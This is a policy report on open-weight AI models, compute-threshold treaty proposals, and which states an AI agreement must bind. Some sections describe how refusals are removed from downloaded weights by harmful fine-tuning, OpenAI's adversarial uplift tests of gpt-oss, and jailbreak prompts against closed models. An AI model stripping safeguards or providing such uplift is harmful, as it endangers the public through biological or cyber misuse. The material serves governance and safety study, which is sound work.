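# Open-weight AI models and how many states an AI agreement needs

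## What is the breadth problem, and how could open weights move it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its developer. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) gives as current examples the Chinese models DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 and the American models gpt-oss and Gemma 4. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests through the developer's service.

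An international agreement on dangerous AI has to reach every state from which the danger could come, and its breadth problem is the difficulty of getting enough of them to join. Rules that rely on controlling computing power have so far concentrated on training, the expensive process that produces a model. Few states have companies that can train models near the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence, so an agreement on training might need only a few members. But a state that could not train a model can still run one whose weights are public. Whether an agreement therefore needs more members is an open question, and the answer depends on the stage of a model's life at which someone can still prevent the harm.

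### From training to use

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. Each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, the model processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The longest phase, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on large clusters of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, when they usually teach it to refuse harmful requests.

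The developer can then host the finished model itself and sell access, or publish the weights. Some users then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour or add a skill, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on X-ray images, while someone with worse intentions might train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Inference means running a trained model to obtain outputs, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

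| Stage | Who can act if the model is closed | Who can act if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, its chip and data-centre suppliers, its government | The same |
| Release or hosting | The developer, which sets the terms of access and can withdraw it | The developer, once, before publication; afterwards only the websites that carry copies |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, if it offers fine-tuning as a service | Anyone with a copy and enough chips |
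| Inference | The developer, which can log, filter and refuse requests | Whoever runs the model, the owner of the machines, the government of the place where they stand |

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterward, because copies persist on private machines. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does little to stop a determined one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. Keeping weights closed therefore preserves a means of control but doesn't guarantee that it works.

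People often call open-weight models "open source", though most are not. OECD's *AI openness* divides the parts a developer can open or withhold into code, documentation, and data, and counts the weights as data. A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, so others can study how the developer made the model and, with enough chips, try to reproduce it. With the weights alone, they can adapt the model but not reproduce it. For an agreement on dangerous AI, the difference between closed and open-weight models matters more than the difference between open-weight and open-source models, because the weights are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

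Licences may not prevent the uses they forbid. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military use.

### Breadth, depth and the state that stays out

Scholars of treaties describe an agreement by its breadth, the number of states it binds, and its depth, how much it demands of each. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argue that there is a trade-off between the two, and that it will affect AI agreements because the states that lead in AI are powerful and wary of global rules. They give the example of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators wanted the United States to join but expected the Senate to reject binding targets, so they settled for a system of pledges and reviews that placed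 few legal duties on any state.

The trade-off between breadth and depth does not always hold. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces it to an assumption that every member must accept the same policy. If eleven states, ranked from most to least keen to cut pollution, vote by majority on one common level, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the five keenest join, the third state's preference wins, and the cuts are deeper. When Gilligan instead lets states bargain over a separate level for each member, adding a reluctant state no longer weakens the others' cuts, and the trade-off disappears. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both allowed different levels for different members.

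That result leaves room for an AI agreement that requires a great deal of a few states and little of the rest. It may not carry over to AI, though, because Gilligan's model deals with harms like pollution, where each state's cut helps somewhat whatever the others do. In *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017) provide some statistical evidence that more specific obligations lowered participation in the treaties they studied. Monitoring and enforcement did not lower it, and offers of assistance raised it.

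How broad an agreement must be depends on the kind of harm. In an essay for Resources, *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the economist Scott Barrett contrasts deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country could do for everybody, with eradicating smallpox, which needed every country. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers there had failed to contain it. Climate change is a third case, because the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. Some AI harms, such as fraud, resemble emissions, so an agreement that covers half the world's fraudsters is worth having. A model able to cause a worldwide catastrophe looks more like smallpox, because a single one anywhere may be enough.

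For harms of that second sort, a single non-party, a state that the agreement does not bind, can undo the restraint of all the parties. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban the development of AI far beyond human ability. It cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as having probably kept the number of nuclear states down, though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without signing and North Korea did so after leaving. The draft's first article therefore requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to dissuade and prevent the development of such AI in non-party states.

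Not every agreement needs every state. Gilligan counts only the states relevant to a problem, so a treaty to clean up the Black Sea needs the countries on its shores. When the Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. The breadth problem for AI depends on which states are relevant. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that governance may have to apply to all countries, particularly those whose firms are at the frontier. It also warns that a small club of like-minded states would reach decisions faster but may find it harder to enlist others later.

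### Two ways out of an agreement

An agreement may not stop someone outside it from training a dangerous model (the training route). For example, the United States and China could both stop training models above a certain size, while a company in a third state that has not signed buys enough chips to train one. The United Nations panel finds computing power, data and engineering talent concentrated in a handful of firms in a handful of countries, so few actors can take this route for now. More could take it if many owners of scattered chips, possibly including consumer ones, could pool them to train a model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) examines methods for doing this and describes progress since early 2024 as impressive, though how far the methods will scale remains unclear.

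In the release route, by contrast, weights made in one place become available to people the agreement does not reach, because the developer publishes them or somebody steals or leaks them. As a harmless example, Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. Singapore did not have to train Qwen from scratch, and Alibaba cannot take back the published weights. If the available weights were for a model that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, a group with suitable machines could use them in any country, including one that had not signed the agreement. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Geopolitical Considerations* warns that other countries could also use American models to strengthen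 their military and intelligence capabilities, perhaps substantially.

### The hypothesis

Let T be the set of states in which somebody could train a dangerous model, and R the set in which somebody could run one. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so T lies inside R and is probably much smaller. As long as the weights stay closed, people in the rest of R can use the model only through a developer in T, and an agreement that binds every state in T can govern that developer. The hypothesis is that publication removes this bottleneck: **if weights are published, the states that matter are no longer only those able to train a dangerous model (T), but all those where one can be run (R).**

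For this to hold, somebody must publish or leak the weights of a dangerous model, and the harm must come from using the model rather than from making it. R must also be a good deal larger than T, and the evidence on this is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers the case where developers get better results mainly by spending more computing power each time a model is used. Open weights would then matter less, because a download is of limited use to anyone who cannot pay to run it at full strength. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the opposite trend, in which engineers compress abilities that once needed a data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware. Both can be true of different models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models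 still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of those models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. R would then be large for small models but less so for the strongest.

### Where the problem might sit instead

One answer is that the breadth problem remains one of training. Nobody can publish weights that nobody has trained, so an agreement that stops dangerous training throughout T also prevents the release of dangerous weights. This answer is stronger if the worst danger is loss of control, meaning harm by an AI system that acts against human intentions and that people cannot stop or correct, since such a system might do its damage from inside the developer's own data centre. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they find no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. However, their framework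 comes partly from Z.AI, a company that publishes models itself, and the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance when the catastrophe in question has not happened.

The training answer would be stronger if research found that dangerous abilities appear only after training runs too large to hide, and that neither fine-tuning nor heavier inference can raise a smaller model to the same level. Ord's scenario, in which models use heavy computing at inference, complicates this answer. It would make open weights less important, but it would also undermine limits that governments define by the amount of computing used in training.

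Those who think the problem moves to deployment accept the hypothesis in full. They expect dangerous weights to reach the public sooner or later, perhaps because a model below the negotiated limit turns out to be dangerous, and think governments will then have to watch the places where people run models. An agreement would then need more parties and a new kind of duty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sketches inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, triggered by unusual patterns of computing or credible reports of forbidden deployments. A published model would support this view if it gave real help with a serious attack, lost its safeguards cheaply, and ran on machines that most countries have. The loss of safeguards is the best documented part, since Bengio and colleagues cite research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled them. There is least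 evidence of catastrophe, and Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, though they warned against reading that as proof of safety.

Another possibility is that the problem arises at release. Publishing strong weights is a single decision by one organisation, which must already hold them. An agreement would again need roughly the states in T, but their companies could keep training as long as they withheld the weights of their most dangerous models. That is a shallower demand than a ban on training, and there are signs of interest in it. The Wire China calls open-weight governance an unusually promising subject for talks between Washington and Beijing, and *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that China is moving towards security reviews before frontier releases.

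A release rule works only if every developer follows it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The rule looks sufficient if few organisations can produce such weights, if thieves seldom obtain them, and if an ability that one developer withholds takes a long time to appear in another developer's open model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft. The time it takes for open models to catch up is harder to interpret, because it reflects what developers now choose to publish as well as what they can build. If it is short because training is becoming cheaper, T itself is growing, and a release agreement among today's developer states would have to keep adding members.

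## Which states must join an agreement that limits training?

Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of specialised AI chips, and only a handful of companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculating. It uses lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Aaron Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), guessed that about three factories make all the key processors.

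Governments can count chips and track them from factory to data centre, which they cannot do with software. An agreement on training could therefore start with the states where companies design and make chips and the states where companies use them at scale. China is in the second group and is entering the first as its own chip industry emerges.

### What the draft agreement would limit

This idea underlies *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published in November 2025. They fear loss of control more than misuse, and they want superintelligence banned until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

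The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Parties would ban every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those of the most advanced models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

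A second limit applies to chips. Anyone with a cluster faster than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A small group with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

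The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which they could later enlarge. The council would decide by consensus, so either state could block a decision. Taiwan's participation is essential, but its disputed status makes it hard to include. The draft's solution is based on how nuclear treaties handle Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

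Two states would lead the halt, but Scher and colleagues write that it "must extend to all countries" to be effective. The draft needs the consent of only a few states and relies on pressure to constrain the rest. Parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, and could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

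### The models that already exist

A ban on new training does not remove models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, and Scher and colleagues expected many of them to have public weights by the time an agreement took effect. They concede that preventing people from using these models is not feasible. Instead, they propose limiting further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

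For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about a thirtieth of the original training. The cap is meant to stop someone from turning an old model into a much stronger one, but it leaves plenty of room to change how the model behaves. Even in a state that had joined the agreement, a fine-tuning run below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, whatever its purpose. The cap would be harder to enforce than the main ban, because 16 undeclared chips running at the speed given above would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days rather than two years.

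The articles do not prohibit publishing the weights of a newly trained model if the training was lawful. Open weights come up mainly in an appendix on immediate steps. It suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and for testing them, with biological weapons as the example.

The draft governs the hypothesis's training states (T) and mostly leaves alone the states that can only run a model (the rest of R). Parties would have to monitor their large clusters, mainly to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training or research. Running an old model would remain legal. This concession keeps the agreement narrow, because it needs no extra members or inspectors for the places where people use downloaded models. In return, the parties accept whatever harm those models can do.

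Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the exempt models can do when the agreement begins. Scher said in August 2025 that banning training while leaving other uses free works if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, and that otherwise the line would have to be drawn somewhere else. The exemption covers every model that exists when the treaty enters into force, so each strong model published before then adds to those that remain in circulation.

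### Can a coalition manage without the rest?

A country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching the frontier as it stood at the pause, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

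In a separate essay, MIRI answers the objection that an agreement is useless unless every state joins. It begins by listing many problems that non-parties could cause. Most obviously, a non-party could train a forbidden model on purpose. It could also take in researchers who emigrate, host secret projects for a party, or improve algorithms until a much smaller cluster is enough. Its companies would avoid the costs of compliance and could undercut their competitors in party states, who would then lobby against joining. Monitoring even a harmless non-party costs money, which may discourage small countries from signing early, when few members share the cost.

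The essay also mentions that a non-party could develop a model more capable than any available in the party states, which would make inference more dangerous. If the developer published the weights, people in the party states could download and run the model too.

MIRI argues that most of these dangers require chips, and that no outsider could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition. The chips that non-parties already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete, but they would work until then, so MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large stocks of them join too. On this view, the necessary members are the leading developers, the states that control links in the supply chain, and any others with large numbers of chips.

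Members would get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and a discount on the costs. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services as well as the loss of chips. Members' citizens and companies would also be forbidden to assist banned research anywhere in the world, so they could not avoid the ban by moving a laboratory abroad.

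Denying chips to countries outside the agreement would also partly limit their use of released models. A country short of chips could download the largest models but could not run them at a competitive cost. The effect is incomplete because small models need few chips, and because the draft would let non-parties rent computing power in party states under monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that parties could withdraw this access if necessary.

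The case for a partial coalition is fairly strong for training at the frontier, where a project needs thousands of chips that it cannot make itself. The case is weaker for dealing with a state that refuses to give in. MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek forbidden technology. But according to the commentary on the draft's withdrawal article, sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The world has lived with a nuclear North Korea, whereas the draft treats a single superintelligence as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Smugglers also evade export controls, and Scher and colleagues think they have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

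The coalition's two leading members, the United States and China, must also want a halt, and the draft acknowledges that neither was worried enough as of mid-2025. It suggests that they start with modest steps, such as a joint pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and agree to binding limits only after they have tested ways of checking on each other.

### How other proposals draw the line

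Other authors have chosen different limits and members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, including a United Nations treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, a treaty by Tolga Bilge, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, and the plan of the campaign group PauseAI. It then proposes its own treaty.

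| Proposal | Where regulation of training starts | Stricter limits | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | Above 10²⁴, only a joint international institution may develop models | Open to states generally, through the UN |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³, only a joint laboratory; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, nobody | Multilateral treaty |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | None listed | States certified as meeting common standards, which restrict trade in AI products with the others |
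| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | The United States and China first, then the EU |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A judgement of risk, not a number | A joint laboratory above "tolerable" risk, a ban above "unacceptable" risk | Broad convention, with details in later protocols |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A number for national AI safety institutes to set | A pause for any model the institutes judge too risky | Must include the United States and China |

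The lowest and highest thresholds in the first column differ by a factor of 10,000, which affects how many countries a treaty must cover as much as how strictly it limits training. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²¹ FLOP in under 18 hours, but would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁵. A treaty that regulates from 10²¹ therefore has to cover any country with a decent university cluster, while one that starts at 10²⁵ can focus on a few large companies. Later proposals have not converged on a threshold. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, outright bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

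The proposals differ less on membership, and those that name particular states name the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for other states to join. They cite research that found treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement. If the United States and China adopted Trager's scheme, other countries would have a strong commercial reason to seek certification, even if they cared little about the danger.

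### What if chips stop being scarce?

The argument for a small membership assumes that a dangerous training run needs more chips than anyone can hide. Koopmanschap and Barten test this by asking how well each part of chip control would work as the number of chips needed falls. They expect the supply of new chips to remain controllable, since production is unlikely to spread in the coming years and governments could halt it as a last resort. They are also fairly confident about controlling chips in monitored facilities, because inspectors can always cut the power. They expect efforts to find existing, undeclared chips to fail first.

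The next table sets their account of what gives a data centre away beside the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | A constant load of 10 megawatts and heavy cooling equipment, unusual on a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | A load of 1 megawatt and chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
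| 100 | 117 days | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Exempt from monitoring |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. They conclude that clusters of 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. Records of sales and ownership help, but have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use.

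The draft's low limit makes this problem worse. A project at the frontier needs thousands of chips, but 100 would be enough to break the 10²⁴ ban in four months, and a cluster that small could be almost anywhere. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They allow two years to register the smallest clusters, and rely on sales records, informers and domestic police where satellites are no use. These methods work best in countries that cooperate, so a lower limit increases the value of each additional member.

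Better algorithms would shrink the necessary cluster further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 exempt chips could produce it in nine days. T would then include nearly every country, even if nobody published any weights.

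To prevent this, the draft bans research into more efficient training and into training across scattered machines. It estimates that about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Scher nevertheless called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Verification would be weakest where the coalition has no authority. MIRI thinks that a non-member state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in computing, but gives no supporting calculation.

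### What if the danger is in models already trained?

The other assumption is that the danger comes from new training. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence by much. That was a cautious judgement about one kind of harm, and models have improved a good deal since. It also has little bearing on misuse, for which a much weaker model might be enough.

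An old model can also become more useful without further training. The draft's definition of training methods excludes prompting, the way users phrase and structure their requests, because prompting does not alter the weights. The draft acknowledges that someone might discover a way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on some critical test, and it would have the treaty's technical body watch for such discoveries.

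Scher and colleagues say that if a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone already existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Controls on inference would be harder to verify. With present methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could prevent large training runs by limiting the cables. Harmful and harmless inference run on the same equipment, so inspectors could only tell them apart by looking at what the model was being asked to do. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would be more invasive, but leave unclear how difficult they would be. For a model with public weights, the controls would have to cover all of R.

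## What can someone do with downloaded weights?

The number of places that controls on inference would have to reach depends on what people can do with downloaded weights and what else they need. Storage is a minor obstacle. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, in July 2026. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder, because all the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips.

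### What it takes to run a large model

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the size of each. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which occupy 671 GB at one byte each. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the model uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Which weights it uses changes from token to token, so all 671 billion must be in memory, but the model does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. Kimi K3 has the same kind of design. Anyone with enough memory can therefore run such models with fairly little computing power.

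The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size illustrates how much the hardware demands of training a model differ from those of running one. Each chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Training never reaches that peak, and at 40 percent utilisation the sixteen chips together perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Each chip has 80 GB of memory, for a total of 1,280 GB.

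| Task | Requirement | On sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train DeepSeek-R1 from scratch | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 20 years |
| Train an existing model further, up to the draft's cap | 10²³ FLOP | About six months |
| Run DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per weight | 671 GB | Fits |
| Run DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per weight | 1,342 GB | Does not fit |
| Run Kimi K3 at half a byte per weight | 1,400 GB | Does not fit |

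The training figure comes from details that DeepSeek published. Epoch AI multiplies the 37 billion active weights by 14.8 trillion tokens of training text and by six operations for each pairing, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train the model to reason. Epoch AI estimates 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first round of this and perhaps as much again for a second round, which DeepSeek described in less detail. The reinforcement learning estimates could be too high by a factor of two, because DeepSeek did not say how many questions the model worked on at once. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, since pre-training alone would occupy sixteen H100s for 15 years.

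The assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second is also reasonable. Epoch AI's account of DeepSeek's training run implies about 3.4 × 10¹⁴, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. The job would take 23 years at DeepSeek's speed and about eight at the more optimistic speed assumed in the draft treaty.

Kimi K3 is too big for this cluster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion weights stored at half a byte each, which comes to 1,400 GB, and the actual files are somewhat larger. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running the model on sixteen H200s, a later chip with 141 GB of memory, with the weights alone taking up about 103 GB on each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require that cluster to be monitored, since it sets its limit by memory as well as by speed. The exemption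 therefore covers a cluster that can run the best open-weight model of early 2025, but not one that can run Kimi K3 as published.

Engineers can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Large models lose little performance. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that shrinks from 646 GB at one byte per weight to 370 GB at about half a byte, and keeps 99 percent of its average score over eleven tests. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model with 375 billion weights loses less than one point from similar treatment, while two models with 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion weights lose between five and seven. Users can also download copies that are already quantised. For *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers downloaded a half-byte copy of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, because the full version was too large for their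 chips.

Compressing Kimi K3 gains less, because Moonshot AI had already trained it to work with half-byte weights. It would have to shrink by at least another fifth to fit into 1,280 GB with some memory left for running it.

A user can run downloaded weights without owning any chips. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expected large cloud platforms to offer the model once its weights were public, in effect distributing it through other companies' data centres. A company that hosts a model can still filter what its customers ask, but customers who rent the bare machines and install the model themselves decide on their own filters.

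### Further training

The draft's cap on further training is about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the first round of R1's reasoning training, so it would prevent someone with DeepSeek's methods of early 2025 from repeating that step. Smaller changes would fall well under the cap. In one of the last stages of making R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's figures imply that this took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in five days, and the draft would not require approval for that amount.

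Memory may be a tighter limit than time. Retraining every weight in a model usually takes several times as much memory as running the model, so sixteen H100s could run R1 but could not retrain all of it in the ordinary way. Their owner would have to train only a small set of added weights or choose a smaller model.

Tse and colleagues warn that even fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

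### Removing the safeguards

Downloaded weights include a model's safety training but not the filters on the developer's own service. Some developers have given their models little safety training. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

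When a model refuses requests, someone who has its weights can usually remove the refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that training on a small number of harmful examples can be enough. In 2025, OpenAI staff brought the refusal rate of the company's own open-weight model close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safety training harder to remove. They often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred, according to work cited in *TamperBench* (2026). *TamperBench* introduced a common set of tests for such defences, and most of the ones that developers apply after pre-training failed.

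Closed models have similar weaknesses. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that bypassed the safeguards of two leading closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses for every user at once.

### How dangerous could a modified model become?

Once a model no longer refuses requests, its abilities limit how dangerous it is. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to find out how much a capable attacker could increase those abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with a strong technical team, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The staff played this role themselves and further trained the larger of the two gpt-oss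 models, which has about 120 billion weights, with the methods OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

They first removed the model's refusals. They then trained one version further in biology and in using a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They tested whether either version would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat.

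The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it now answered questions that the original had refused. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the biology version did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than an updated DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

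Training gpt-oss in hacking improved its performance very little. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

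OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The company then published the weights.

This is better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. It also has limits, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore biology texts that OpenAI had left out of the original training. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that stand in for dangerous ones. The researchers compared their modified model with unmodified open-weight models, which understates what those models could do if they were modified too. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release.

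An attacker with the budget assumed in the study could also exceed the draft treaty's cap on further training several times over, if nobody was monitoring the machines. Epoch AI priced an hour on one of DeepSeek's chips at $2, so a million dollars buys half a million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed used above.

A result from August 2025 also cannot settle the matter for later models. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued. They also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the one before. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there is no other known frontier open-weight model whose developer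 reported such hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

### Safeguards that might survive release

If training cannot reliably hide a dangerous ability, a developer could try to keep the model from acquiring it, mainly by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Even with a second stage that checked flagged documents more carefully, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation that went into training.

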